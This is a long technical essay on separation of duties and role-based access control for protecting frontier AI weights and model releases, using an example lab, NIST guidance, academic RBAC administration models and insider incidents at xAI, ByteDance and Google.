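As a family of models grows, the rule may disqualify nearly everyone. Sandhu met a similar problem with ledger accounts. One account may have hundreds of debits and credits, while the organisation employs only a few dozen clerks. Requiring a different person for each entry would, he wrote, "paralyze the organization". He kept full histories only for short-lived items such as vouchers. For accounts, he recorded only the steps that happen once, such as opening and closing. A rule could still bar the supervisor who opened an account from approving cheques charged to it.

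The lab could ignore its records from before the last ancestor that an independent person approved for release. Dana could then approve a distant descendant of her work, but if she had planted a fault that the first approver missed, she would be the one reviewing it. If this still leaves too few eligible approvers, it may be simpler to appoint one who never trains models, which returns the lab to a static rule.

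### Choosing between the rules

| | Static (SSD) | Session-based (DSD) | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Roles a person holds | Roles active in one session | Steps a person takes on one checkpoint |
| What it stops | A current Trainer approving any checkpoint | A person, or malware, using both roles in one session | A Trainer approving a checkpoint they worked on, or its recorded descendants |
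| What it misses | Approval after a change of job | Approval in another session | Work missing from the records |
| Main cost | Fewer people can approve | People have to switch roles | The lab must build and maintain the history |
| What it must record | Role assignments | Active roles in each session | Who did what to which checkpoint, which accounts belong to whom, and each checkpoint's parents |

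Simon and Zurko considered static separation unrealistic because people often have good reasons to act in both roles. That objection is weaker at a lab where few people need to approve releases, and a static rule has the advantage of working even when the logs have gaps. The history-based rule is worth the extra effort when the people best qualified to judge a model also train their own models.

A lab that chooses the history-based rule should still keep the DSD constraint. If the lab separates only training from approval, Dana is allowed to approve checkpoint 42. Without DSD, she could have both roles active while training another model, and malware in that session could approve 42 in her name.

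## Which duties should be separated when a model is trained, evaluated and released?

Before a lab can choose between static, session-based and history-based rules, it has to decide which duties conflict. Official guidance leaves most of that decision to the lab. The separation-of-duties control (AC-5) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a general catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, requires each organisation to identify and document its own list of duties that need separating, and then to set people's access to support the separation.

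In its discussion of the control, NIST says that different people should carry out different system support functions, and that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit. At the example lab, this separates Hilde's job from Omar's. NIST also notes that violations can span several systems. For example, Paulo has no permission to sign release records, but he may be able to forge one if he administers the server that stores them. The lab would miss this if it checked only the release system.

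### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through a series of overlays, each of which selects and adjusts controls for one kind of system. In October 2026, NIST renamed the series to comply with an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists security controls for developers as a proposed use case. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, that overlay would map the catalogue's controls to two existing documents, one on secure development of generative AI and one draft on managing the misuse of powerful models.

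In January, NIST (2026) issued the most detailed overlay text so far, an outline for organisations that use predictive AI, for example to forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. NIST plans to finish the series, including the volume for developers, in 2027 if it has the resources.

Frontier developers can already follow the outline's advice on least privilege, which covers services, training pipelines and AI agents as well as people. NIST suggests giving each pipeline its own identity and limiting service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. Separate identities also make the records used for history-based rules more reliable.

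The outline's controls do not include AC-5, the control for separation of duties, though NIST describes the list as incomplete. The outline assumes that an organisation already applies NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, which includes AC-5 according to Tarleton State University's campus security policy, *AC-5*. So NIST expects separation of duties but has not yet told AI developers which duties to separate. NIST also intends to revisit the assumption of moderate impact. That level seems too low for frontier weights, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

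### The example lab's conflicting duties

The lab therefore has to write its own list. Six pairs of duties matter most:

| Duties | What one person could do with both | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluating | Plant a fault, or train the model to pass the tests, and report a good result | History-based, with a session-based rule as well | Many researchers do both jobs, and the conflict concerns only checkpoints they trained |
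| Training and approving release | Release a model with a fault they planted | Static, with a history check as well | Few people approve releases, so a ban costs little; the history covers people who change jobs |
| Evaluating and approving release | Write a careless or false report and accept it | History-based | Experience of evaluation makes a better approver, and does no harm on other people's reports |
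| Approving and deploying | Put a model into service before anyone can object | Static | The roles belong to different teams, and nobody needs both |
| Operating storage and reading its access logs | Copy weights and ignore the evidence | Static | The operator's own actions fill much of the log, so there is little they could fairly review |
| Granting access and auditing it | Take a role, misuse it, give it up and pass the audit | Static | The administrator can create the very access that the audit is meant to find |

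The lab doesn't rely on a session-based rule alone to separate any pair of duties, because a person who holds both roles could log in again and use the other role. It adds such a rule for training and evaluating, where Dana holds both roles, to protect against malware.

Hilde can introduce all four static rules at once, since none of the seven employees holds two roles that the rules forbid combining. For the history-based rules, let `evaluated(c)` be everyone who has written an evaluation report on checkpoint c, and `all_trainers(c)` everyone who trained it or its ancestors:

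- u may write the report on c only if u ∉ `all_trainers(c)`
- u may approve c only if u ∉ `all_trainers(c)` ∪ `evaluated(c)`

Every release then takes at least three people, as the lab's policy requires, and Dana keeps both her roles. Ruth could also become an Evaluator and try out checkpoint 41 before she signs, because the rule depends on who wrote the report, not who ran the model.

The same person can train and deploy a model, provided that someone else approves the release and the deployment program compares the file's hash with the one in the signed release record. That check lets a Deployer ship only the approved checkpoint. Without it, any Deployer could ship a different checkpoint under the approver's signature, and separating approval from deployment would achieve little.

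The rule about storage logs also needs to be enforced technically. If the access log is on the same server as the checkpoints, Wen can delete entries as the server's administrator without becoming an Auditor. The server should send each entry immediately to a machine that the infrastructure team does not run. Wen can keep the logs he needs for his work, such as reports of failing disks.

Omar is both the Security Lead and the Auditor, so he can tell Hilde whom to assign to a role and later audit her decision. No rule about roles in the access system would detect this conflict, because he never uses her permissions. The lab could solve it by having the Auditor report to someone outside the security team.

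### Why theft needs a different remedy

These rules work because releasing a bad model takes four permissions, which the lab can give to different people, whereas stealing checkpoint 41 may take only read permission.

The formal definition of a separation policy excludes a theft that needs only one permission, such as reading a checkpoint. Li and colleagues wrote ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩ for a task that needs n permissions and at least k people, and they required that 1 < k ≤ n. When n = 1, no value of k meets this requirement. If the lab ignored the requirement and set k to 2, the policy would forbid any one person from having every permission in the set {read}, so nobody could read the checkpoint.

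Two of the lab's roles each allow a person to take the weights without anyone else's help. Trainers can read the file, and Storage Operators can back it up or move it, which is equivalent to reading it if they can choose the destination. Making the two roles mutually exclusive would not prevent theft, because either role is enough. The lab can reduce the number of people in each role, but everyone who remains can still act alone.

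To require a second person, the lab has to split the operation itself. It can replace "read" with two permissions, one to request access and the other to approve a request, and let a program open the file only when it has both. Theft then takes two permissions, and a separation rule can apply:

u may approve request q only if u ≠ `requester(q)`

This history-based rule applies to each request instead of each checkpoint. A static rule would be stricter than necessary, since one Trainer can safely approve another's request. Anthropic recommends this kind of design, in which nobody has standing access to critical production systems and employees ask a coworker for time-limited access, giving a business reason. The Frontier Model Forum's "quorum-based access" similarly requires two or more privileged administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks.

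Requiring a colleague's approval to copy the weights would be safer than requiring it to open them. If an approval opens the file to Dana for an afternoon, she can copy it unsupervised for a purpose she never mentioned. Instead, training programs would read the weights inside the cluster without giving anyone the file, and the only way to get a file out would be an "export" operation. Each export would need an approval that names the checkpoint and its destination. Dana could then train all day without asking anybody, and her colleagues would see few enough requests to read them properly. Wen's backups would go to fixed destinations, and he would need an approval to send one anywhere else.

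### Changes to Grok's system prompt

Public accounts of insider incidents at AI companies are few and mostly brief, but they give some idea of which rules would have mattered. In 2025, xAI twice reported that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message, so changing it can alter the answers every user gets without changing the weights.

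In February, users noticed that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quoted xAI co-founder Babuschkin, who wrote that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". On this account, one person could both write an instruction and deploy it. A history-based rule that barred the author of a change from approving it would have stopped the employee from deploying it alone, as long as the software refused unapproved changes.

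Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, because users could see the prompt and xAI reversed the change once they pointed it out. That defence is reasonable for a prompt, which anyone can read and an engineer can quickly restore, but it would be a poor one for weights, because a planted fault is harder to spot and a theft can't be reversed.

By May, xAI had a code review process for prompt changes. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the company wrote that someone had "circumvented" this process and made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts, and have a monitoring team on duty day and night. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering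 for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the change.

The weakness in May was that someone could still change the live prompt without going through the review, so another written rule would not have helped. The second half of AC-5 addresses this by requiring access permissions that support the separation. In practice, only the deployment program should be able to change the live prompt, and it should reject any change that a second person has not approved. Even this might not have been enough, since xAI did not explain in its statement how the person got around the review. A bypass through an administrator's account would need a different remedy from approval by a careless reviewer.

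The example lab has a similar gap, because its permissions cover checkpoint 41 but not the system prompt deployed with it. The lab should treat a new prompt as a release, with an author, a separate approver and a record. In its January outline, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter the behaviour of a predictive AI model.

### Sabotage at ByteDance and theft at Google

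In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, confirmed that an intern it had dismissed in August had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project. The company denied any effect on its commercial products or large models, and said online claims about 8,000 graphics chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated.

Separating the six pairs of duties in the lab's table would not have stopped the intern. Those separations protect customers from a bad release, but the intern disrupted the research itself, and spoiling a training run can take a single step. Least privilege would have helped more, because an intern who can write only to their own runs cannot spoil a colleague's. Where a team shares its training code, the lab can require one person to propose each change and another to approve it, as it does with exports. If somebody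 notices the damage in time, backups limit the loss to the work done since the last good checkpoint.

The court case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In an indictment unsealed in March 2024, US prosecutors accused him of taking confidential files that he could access through his job. The files were about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors alleged that over about a year he copied material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

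No rule against combining roles would have stopped Ding, because he needed only to read the files. An approval step might have reduced the number of files he could reach, but a colleague would presumably have approved the ones he needed for his work. There was a better chance of stopping him if someone else noticed the files leaving, but he made that harder by converting them first. A thief could not take a frontier model's weights this way, because terabytes of data do not fit in a notes application. That is a reason to require the second approval for exports of weights, which can leave by only a few routes, and to expect it to protect documents and code less well.

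### Experimental checkpoints and release candidates

Separating duties slows research, and delay is expensive when a training cluster costs so much to run. Anthropic concedes that security can sometimes interfere with productivity, but believes creative solutions can limit the effect.

Separating training from evaluation would be the most disruptive, because researchers do both in a single loop. Dana trains for a few hours, tests the result, changes a setting and trains again. If her run saves a checkpoint every four hours for 30 days, it produces 180 of them. If Igor took half a day to test each one, he would need 90 days, and Dana would have to leave the cluster idle or continue without results. She may also be the better tester, since the person who trained a model often has the best idea of where it will fail.

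These are good objections to separating every evaluation, but most checkpoints never leave the research cluster. If Dana misjudges an experiment, she wastes some time and computing, and a second person's check would rarely be worth the wait. The lab can save its strict rules for release candidates, the few checkpoints that it is considering putting into service:

| Role | Experimental checkpoints | Release candidates |
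|---|---|---|
| Trainer | read, write and run inside the cluster | none |
| Evaluator | run | run; write the evaluation report |
| Release Approver | none | read the report; sign the release record |
| Deployer | none | deploy after approval |
| Storage Operator | back up, move, delete | back up |

A checkpoint would pass from one column to the other as follows:

1. Dana nominates a checkpoint for release.
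2. A program copies it to a separate store, where nobody can change it, and records its hash and its ancestors.
3. Igor, who trained neither the checkpoint nor its ancestors, tests the copy and writes the report. Dana can suggest tests but cannot write the report.
4. Ruth reads the report and signs or refuses.
5. If Ruth signs, Paulo deploys the copy.

If Igor finds a fault, Dana repairs it in the experimental area and nominates a new candidate. The delay now affects a handful of checkpoints instead of 180.

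Giving Trainers permission to run experimental checkpoints also makes it easier to allow only one active role at a time, because Dana can watch test results while she adjusts a run without switching to Evaluator. NIST's catalogue supports this arrangement with a control on separate processing domains, which lets a user have extra privileges inside one virtual machine but not in others.

Even during experiments, the lab must record who trained each checkpoint from the start of a run, or the history will have gaps when somebody nominates a checkpoint. Igor also needs tests that the Trainers have not seen. If Dana has spent a month adjusting the model to do well on the lab's usual tests, it will pass them no matter who runs them.

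The lab also has to decide what counts as release. Once employees rely on an experimental checkpoint for their own work, such as writing the lab's code, a fault in it can do damage even if no customer uses the model. The lab should treat that use as a deployment and require the checkpoint to become a candidate first.

This relaxation should not extend to copying. A release candidate and the experimental checkpoint behind it contain the same weights, so both are equally useful to a thief, and every export of either needs a second person's approval.

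## Who may grant access to the weights?

Separation rules limit which roles a person may combine, but they don't determine who gets a role. Hilde assigns roles at the example lab. If she makes a dishonest friend a Trainer, the friend can read checkpoint 41 without violating any separation rule. The NIST standard offers little protection against this, because it defines the commands that change roles but not who may issue them.

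### Commands without an issuer

The standard's AssignUser command takes two inputs, a user and a role. Under ANSI's 2004 text, the command is valid if both exist and the user does not already have the role. GrantPermission takes an operation, an object and a role, and has similarly few conditions. Neither command has an input for the person issuing it, so the standard cannot express a rule such as "only Hilde may appoint Trainers". If a product checks assignments against static separation of duty (SSD) constraints, it also applies the same check no matter who makes the assignment.

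The drafters left administration out before researchers had agreed on how to model it. Li and Tripunitara's *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* lists several competing proposals. A lab therefore has to write its own rules or borrow them from one of the research models.

### Using roles to manage roles

The best known of these models is ARBAC97. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) proposes using RBAC to manage RBAC in organisations with too many users and roles for one small security team to handle. Administrative roles are separate from ordinary ones, and each has authority over part of the system.

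ARBAC97 has separate rules for assigning users to roles, assigning permissions to roles, and changing the role hierarchy, because different people often make these decisions. In a bank, the people who run an application know which operations a teller needs, while the personnel department decides who becomes a teller.

A rule for assigning users has three parts:

`can_assign(a, c, R)`

A member of administrative role a may assign a user to any role in the set R if the user meets the prerequisite condition c, which can require the user to hold some roles and not hold others. Administrators usually write R as a range in the hierarchy. The range [x, y] contains every role from x up to y, and a round bracket excludes the role at that end. A range also includes any role that someone later inserts into it. This is convenient in a large company but risky for weights, because an administrator can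 gain control of a new role without anyone deciding that they should.

Suppose the lab hires a second administrator, Tomas, and splits the Access Administrator role in two. Hilde becomes the Research Administrator and Tomas the Release Administrator. Three of Hilde's rules might be:

| Subject | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Users | `can_assign(Research Administrator, Employee ∧ ¬Release Approver, [Trainer, Trainer])` | Hilde may make an employee a Trainer unless that person is a Release Approver |
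| Permissions | `can_assignp(Research Administrator, Trainer ∧ Shareable, [Evaluator, Evaluator])` | Hilde may give Evaluators a permission that Trainers have, if the lab has marked it as shareable |
| Hierarchy | `can_modify(Research Administrator, (Employee, Trainer))` | Hilde may create, delete and link roles that lie between Employee and Trainer |

The condition in the permission rule applies to the permission instead of a person. Shareable is a role with no members. The lab uses it to label permissions that are safe to pass on, such as reading a run's progress report. Sandhu and colleagues suggested the opposite, with a special role that collects the sensitive permissions and rules that all exclude them. For weights, a list of safe permissions is better because every new checkpoint brings a new permission to read it, and if someone forgets to label that permission, Hilde cannot pass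 it on.

The hierarchy rule needs a further restriction, because a link inside Hilde's range can have effects outside it. Suppose the range contains Run Monitor and Run Operator, and someone places Release Approver, a role outside the range, above Run Monitor so that approvers can follow training. If Hilde then places Run Monitor above Run Operator, Release Approvers also inherit the power to operate training runs. ARBAC97 prevents this by forbidding the first link. It requires each range to be "encapsulated", meaning that roles outside it can link to roles inside only through its two ends.

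### Taking access away

ARBAC97 has separate rules for removing people from roles, with no prerequisite conditions. Anyone with authority over a role can remove a member, no matter who appointed them. An assignment also stays in force when the administrator who made it leaves. Sandhu and colleagues reasoned that administrators grant roles because the organisation needs the work done, so Hilde's move to another job is no reason to remove the Trainers she appointed from their role.

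That reasoning fails if Hilde was dishonest or an intruder was using her account. The lab then needs a list of every assignment she made. The user assignment relation doesn't record who made each assignment, so the lab has to get the list from a log.

Removing someone from a role can also have less effect than the administrator expects. Suppose the lab adds a Senior Trainer role above Trainer, and Dana holds both. An ordinary ("weak") revocation of Trainer leaves her in Senior Trainer, so she can still read the weights. A "strong" revocation removes her from both, but only if the administrator has authority over both roles. Otherwise, by default, it does nothing. Administrators should therefore check which permissions a person still has after removing them from a role.

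### Authority that follows the hierarchy

In *Administrative Scope*, Jason Crampton and George Loizou thought ARBAC97 too rigid. They tried thirteen changes to an example hierarchy, none of which they considered unreasonable. ARBAC97 allowed two of the changes, while their own model, SARBAC, allowed eleven. They also noticed that ARBAC97's definition of an encapsulated range, read literally, rules out every range, because the role at the top end counts as an outsider and fails the test.

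SARBAC calculates each administrator's authority from the hierarchy itself. In its simplest form, the administrative scope of a role a is:

S(a) = { s ∈ ROLES | s ≤ a and ↑s \ ↑a ⊆ ↓a }

Here ↑s is the set containing s and every role above it, ↓a is the set containing a and every role below it, and the backslash removes the set on its right from the set on its left. A role s is in the scope of a if every upward path from s goes through a.

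At first, the only path upwards from Run Monitor leads to Trainer, so Run Monitor is in Trainer's scope. Placing Release Approver above Run Monitor creates a second path that bypasses Trainer, which removes Run Monitor from Trainer's scope. SARBAC therefore allows the link that ARBAC97 prohibits, but whoever administers Trainer loses control of Run Monitor. Only an administrator with authority over both Trainer and Release Approver can then change Run Monitor.

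The simplest form of the model would let Trainers administer the roles below their own, but Crampton and Loizou thought this too coarse for many organisations. The full model adds separate links that let an administrative role control an ordinary role without inheriting its permissions, so Hilde can appoint Trainers without being able to read a checkpoint. Each role under anyone's control also has a single lowest administrator, called its "line manager". If the lab lets only a role's line manager change it, Omar knows whom to ask about an unexpected assignment.

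The lab has so few roles that it will rarely change its hierarchy, so SARBAC's flexibility matters less than how it handles the appointment of administrators. ARBAC97 leaves these appointments to a chief security officer. SARBAC can apply the same rules to administrative roles as to any others, so the lab can set conditions on who may become the Research Administrator.

### A harmless-looking route to both roles

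Administrators who each follow sensible rules can still produce a result none of them intended. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* (Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, 2011) warns that one administrator's changes may interact with another's in ways that are hard to see by reading the rules.

Suppose the lab creates a Release Trainee role for people learning to approve releases, and has these rules:

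- Hilde may make an employee a Trainer if they are not a Release Approver.
- Hilde may make an employee a Release Trainee if they are not a Trainer.
- Hilde may remove anyone from Trainer.
- Tomas may promote a Release Trainee to Release Approver.

Tomas's rule doesn't mention Trainers, because Hilde's rule for Release Trainees seems to have excluded them already. Dana, who is a Trainer, now decides to move into release work:

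| Step | Change | Why the rules allow it | Dana's roles, besides Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hilde removes Dana from Trainer | Removal has no conditions | None |
| 2 | Hilde makes her a Release Trainee | She is not a Trainer | Release Trainee |
| 3 | Hilde makes her a Trainer again, to rescue a failing run | She is not a Release Approver | Release Trainee, Trainer |
| 4 | Tomas promotes her | She is a Release Trainee | Release Trainee, Trainer, Release Approver |

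Dana can now train a model and approve its release. This required both administrators, since Hilde cannot appoint Release Approvers and Tomas cannot appoint Trainers.

The route works partly because the system checks a prerequisite only once. Sandhu and colleagues intended prerequisites as "enabling conditions at the moment that assignment is made", so Dana remains a Release Trainee after she becomes a Trainer again. The route also works because an exclusion in one administrator's rule does not bind other administrators. In Sandhu and colleagues' example, a project's security officer cannot put one engineer in both the production and quality roles, but the department's security officer can.

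An SSD constraint on Trainer and Release Approver is more reliable than adding "not a Trainer" to Tomas's rule, because it applies to every administrator and would make step 4 fail. The lab would have to remember to repeat the added condition in every later rule that leads to Release Approver. This supports Crampton and Loizou's decision to leave "does not hold" conditions out of SARBAC. They argued that such conditions are mainly used to enforce static separation, which a separate constraint language can express better.

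### Central constraints and local administrators

Sandhu and colleagues observed that constraints are mostly a convenience when one officer makes every assignment, because a careful officer could get the same result without them. Constraints become much more important when several people administer roles, because the chief security officer can use them to limit what the others can do.

But SSD constraints limit which roles a person can hold together, not which permissions, so a local administrator can still defeat the purpose of a central constraint by changing what the roles allow. For example, Tomas could give Trainers permission to sign release records.

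Two administrators can also expose the raw weights this way. Suppose Tomas may make any employee an Evaluator, and the lab left the Shareable condition out of Hilde's permission rule. Hilde lets Evaluators read checkpoint 41 so they can find out why it fails to load. A week later, Tomas appoints three new Evaluators, believing the role only lets people run models. All three can copy the file, although nobody made them Trainers.

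A lab this size can avoid most of this by delegating less. Hilde and Tomas can share the routine work of assigning people to roles, while one central reviewer reviews any change to the permissions on weights or to the hierarchy above them. Such changes should be rare. Before approving one, the reviewer can run the script that checks people's actual permissions against the separation policy.

### What analysis can find in advance

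That script checks one proposed change at a time. Reachability analysis looks further ahead and asks whether any sequence of permitted changes could lead to a forbidden state. Li and Tripunitara set out several questions of this kind, which the lab might ask as follows:

- **Safety:** could Igor ever gain permission to read checkpoint 41?
- **Availability:** will Paulo always be able to deploy an approved model?
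- **Mutual exclusion:** will Trainer and Release Approver never share a member?
- **Liveness:** could the lab ever be left without a Release Approver?
- **Containment:** will everyone who can read the weights always be an employee?

They found efficient methods for all of these except containment, but the two classes of administrative rules they studied were very simple. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2008) analysed ARBAC97's full rules for assigning and removing users, together with mutual exclusion. They showed that even the simplest question, whether a given user can ever get a given role, is PSPACE-complete. Sasturkar and colleagues reached the same result for administrative RBAC and connected the problem to planning in artificial intelligence, which involves finding a series of actions that leads to a goal.

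PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as the coNP-complete ones that arise with SSD constraints, and no known method solves them all quickly. The question is harder still without ARBAC97's restrictions. Crampton and Loizou cite two independent proofs that it is undecidable for RBAC96's own administrative permissions, which means no program can answer it correctly in every case.

At a small lab, the search is much easier than these results suggest. With ten ordinary roles, one person can have at most 1,024 different sets of roles, and a program can try them all almost instantly. With 50 roles, the number exceeds a quadrillion. Jha and colleagues also found restricted versions of the problem that a program can solve in polynomial time, one of which covers the scheme in Oracle's database. For harder cases, they tried NuSMV, a model checker that searches a system's possible states, and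 XSB, a logic programming language.

The search can follow one person at a time only if nobody's administrative roles change along the way. *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* (Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato) points out that earlier techniques relied on this assumption, and that the obvious method without it is to track every user at once. For seven people and ten roles, that raises the number of states from 1,024 to more than a billion trillion. Keeping administrative appointments out of the ordinary rules therefore makes the lab's rules easier to check, as well as harder to abuse.

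Jha and colleagues' method also covers only changes to who holds which role. They assumed that only trusted people change permissions and the hierarchy, and that those people analyse each change before making it. Their method would find Dana's four-step route but not the one in which Hilde gave Evaluators access to the weights.

An analyst can also use the method to identify whom an organisation has to trust. The analyst names some trusted users, and the program searches for routes that need no action from them. In the paper's example, a bank forbids anyone from being both a loan officer and a cashier, and each role has its own administrator. Bob, a loan officer, cannot become a cashier until the loan officers' administrator removes him from his role, so the bank can rely on that administrator alone to prevent the move.

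Listing an administrator as trusted in this sense can hide a risk. If the example lab lists Hilde as trusted, the program leaves out any changes she could make and finds no way for Dana to get both roles. But Hilde could take the first three steps in good faith. The lab should therefore also run the analysis with nobody listed as trusted, to find routes that honest administrators could create by accident.

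### People who can go around the roles

None of these models restricts someone who can change the underlying systems. The ANSI standard allows vendors to implement GrantPermission by setting an object's access control list, and the central management products that Li and colleagues discussed work similarly. The storage server then checks requests against its own list. Anyone who can edit that list can give themselves read access to checkpoint 41, whatever the role database contains.

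At a lab that rents its computers from a cloud provider, at least three kinds of administrator have this power:

| Administrator | Ways to reach the weights without the Trainer role | Specific protection |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Reset Dana's password and log in as her; add an account to the group that represents Trainers | A second person approves resets for anyone with access to weights, and Dana gets a notice |
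| Cloud account | Give any account new permissions; copy a whole disk; switch off logging | Nobody uses the owner's account for daily work, and any login to it alerts the security team |
| Storage | Open the disk directly; restore a backup on another machine | The lab encrypts the weights, and another team controls the keys |

Encryption protects the weights from Wen only if he cannot also get the keys. If the keys are in the same cloud account as the weights, the account's owner can give himself access to both. The lab needs to keep the keys in a separate account with a different owner.

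The lab should review changes to access rules as it reviews changes to software. It can keep the rules in a file, require a second person to approve each edit, and let only one program apply the approved version to the live systems. An administrator can still change the live settings by hand, so another program should regularly compare them with the file and report any difference. Someone other than the administrators must run that comparison, or an administrator could switch it off before making a change. Even then, the comparison may come too late to stop a theft, because an administrator could add a permission, copy the weights and restore the old setting between two checks.

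Logs help close that gap if they record every change to an account, group or access list, even if someone later reverses it. As with the storage logs, each entry should go straight to a machine that the administrators cannot alter. The lab should treat any stop in the entries as an alarm. Omar audits the grants, so he must not be able to grant access himself.

The lab also has to forbid administrators from granting roles to themselves, because the models allow it. Jha and colleagues' conditions for a valid assignment cover the administrator's authority, the recipient's existing roles and the exclusion constraints, but do not require the administrator and the recipient to be different people. Crampton and Loizou mention in passing that an administrator could assign herself to the roles she controls. The missing condition is short:

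u may assign v to a role only if u ≠ v

This stops Hilde from making herself a Trainer, but she could appoint Tomas and ask him to appoint her in return when their authority overlaps. She could also create an account under an invented name and make it a Trainer. The lab can prevent reciprocal appointments with SSD constraints that stop anyone with an administrative role from holding a role with access to weights. It can prevent invented accounts by letting only the personnel department create accounts. It can also require a request from Ruth, as Research Lead, before Hilde appoints a Trainer. Ruth knows whether the work needs another Trainer, and she cannot make the appointment herself.

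Someone still has to appoint the administrators. Sandhu and colleagues considered a second level of administrative roles to control the first, but judged it unnecessary. They gave the power to the chief security officer, who can also change the hierarchy in any way. For frontier weights, that is too much power for one account. Except in an emergency, the lab can require two people, one of them from outside the security team, to approve any change to an administrative role or to the owner's account.

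## How can a role be limited to a time or a situation?

A role that Hilde grants properly still works at night, at weekends and while its holder is on holiday. Wen needs to move stored checkpoints for only a few hours a week, but anyone who steals his password can move them at any hour. The 2004 standard has no way to limit a role to Tuesday mornings, for example, although researchers had already worked out how to add time limits to roles. Cloud companies now sell some of the same ideas under the name "just-in-time access".

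### Roles on a schedule

*TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001) proposed Temporal RBAC, in which the system enables and disables roles. People can activate a role only while it is enabled. In one of the paper's examples, a role for part-time staff is enabled from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days.

Two kinds of rule do the switching. A periodic event enables or disables a role at set times. A trigger does so in response to a change in another role:

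E₁, …, Eₙ, C₁, …, Cₖ → p : E after Δt

If events E₁ to Eₙ happen while conditions C₁ to Cₖ hold, the system carries out action E after a delay of Δt, with priority p. In a hospital, for example, enabling the night doctor's role can also enable the night nurse's. The system enables the trainee nurse's role two hours after the day nurse's, because day nurses start with urgent work that leaves them no time to supervise.

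When two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority applies. If their priorities are equal, the rule that disables the role applies. A security officer's direct commands have the highest priority by default and can apply to one person. If Hilde sees something odd, she can disable Storage Operator for Wen alone.

Triggers can also contradict each other. Suppose the lab wants nobody to move files during a deployment, so enabling either the Storage Operator or the Deployer role disables the other. If both roles are enabled at the same moment, either trigger could cancel the other, and the rules do not determine which role stays on. Bertino and colleagues wrote a check that maps which events cause or block others and rejects the rules if those links form a loop that includes a block. The check may reject some harmless rules, but it runs quickly.

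### Assigned, enabled and active

Temporal RBAC limits only when a role is enabled. It cannot limit Igor's appointment as an Evaluator to three months, or his use of the role to eight hours at a time. Joshi, Bertino and colleagues (2005), in *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model*, known as GTRBAC, separated three things that a lab can limit:

| | Meaning | What changes it | Example of a limit |
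|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | This person may use the role | An administrator or a schedule | Igor is an Evaluator until 31 March |
| Enabled | The role is available to the people assigned to it | A schedule, a trigger or an administrator | Tuesdays from 09:00 to 13:00 |
| Active | Somebody has switched the role on | The user | Eight hours at a time |

A person can activate a role only while it is both enabled and assigned to them. If a role is enabled from 09:00 to 13:00 and Wen's assignment to it ends at noon on a Tuesday, he can use it for only three hours that day. A rule can deactivate a role but can't activate one for someone, because Joshi and colleagues left that decision to the user.

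### A role that works in one place

A lab may also want to limit where people use a role. *GEO-RBAC* (Damiani, Bertino and colleagues, 2007) defines a spatial role as a pair ⟨r, e⟩, where r is the role's name and e is an area, such as a hospital. The system converts the user's measured position, for example from a phone, into a logical one, such as a sector of the hospital. The role takes effect only if that logical position lies inside e. Doctors might be able to request patient records only while in their own department.

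The example lab could define the role ⟨Storage Operator, machine room⟩. Wen could select it at home, but he would have its permissions only while he was in the room. This would stop an intruder on another continent who had Wen's password, unless the intruder could fake being in the room, but it would not stop Wen himself from misusing the permissions. The model relies on the position it receives, so a badge reader and a terminal wired into the room would be better evidence than a phone.

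Damiani and colleagues use the terms "enable" and "activate" in the opposite order from GTRBAC. In their model, the user first activates a role, and being in the right place then enables it.

### Three rules and one Tuesday

The lab adopts three time limits, written here in a simplified form of GTRBAC's notation:

- (Tuesdays 09:00, enable Storage Operator) and (Tuesdays 13:00, disable Storage Operator)
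- (8 hours, maximum per activation, Evaluator)
- sign release record → enable Deployer, for 4 hours

A program makes the nightly backups, so Wen needs his role only to move and delete files. The second half of his rule matters because an enabled role stays enabled until something disables it.

The Evaluator rule ends sessions that people forget to close, but Igor can activate the role again immediately. GTRBAC can also limit a person's total active time, say to eight hours a day. That would restrict an intruder more, but it could lock Igor out the evening before a launch.

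The Deployer rule goes slightly beyond the published models, whose triggers respond to changes in roles, so the lab would have to add signatures as a trigger itself. The rule is also broad, because when Ruth approves one checkpoint, Paulo gets the Deployer role for all of them, and only the deployment program's hash check stops him from shipping another. GTRBAC allows a narrower version, in which Ruth's signature gives the Deployer role permission for four hours to deploy only the checkpoint she approved.

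On one Tuesday, the rules work as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The schedule enables Storage Operator. Wen activates it and starts moving old checkpoints to cheaper storage |
| 09:30 | Igor activates Evaluator and starts a ten-hour test of checkpoint 41 |
| 13:00 | The schedule disables Storage Operator, with a fifth of Wen's files still to move |
| 14:00 | Ruth signs the release of checkpoint 39, which Igor tested last week. This enables Deployer |
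| 15:00 | Paulo activates Deployer and deploys checkpoint 39 |
| 17:30 | Igor's eight hours run out, with two hours of testing left |
| 18:00 | The system disables Deployer |

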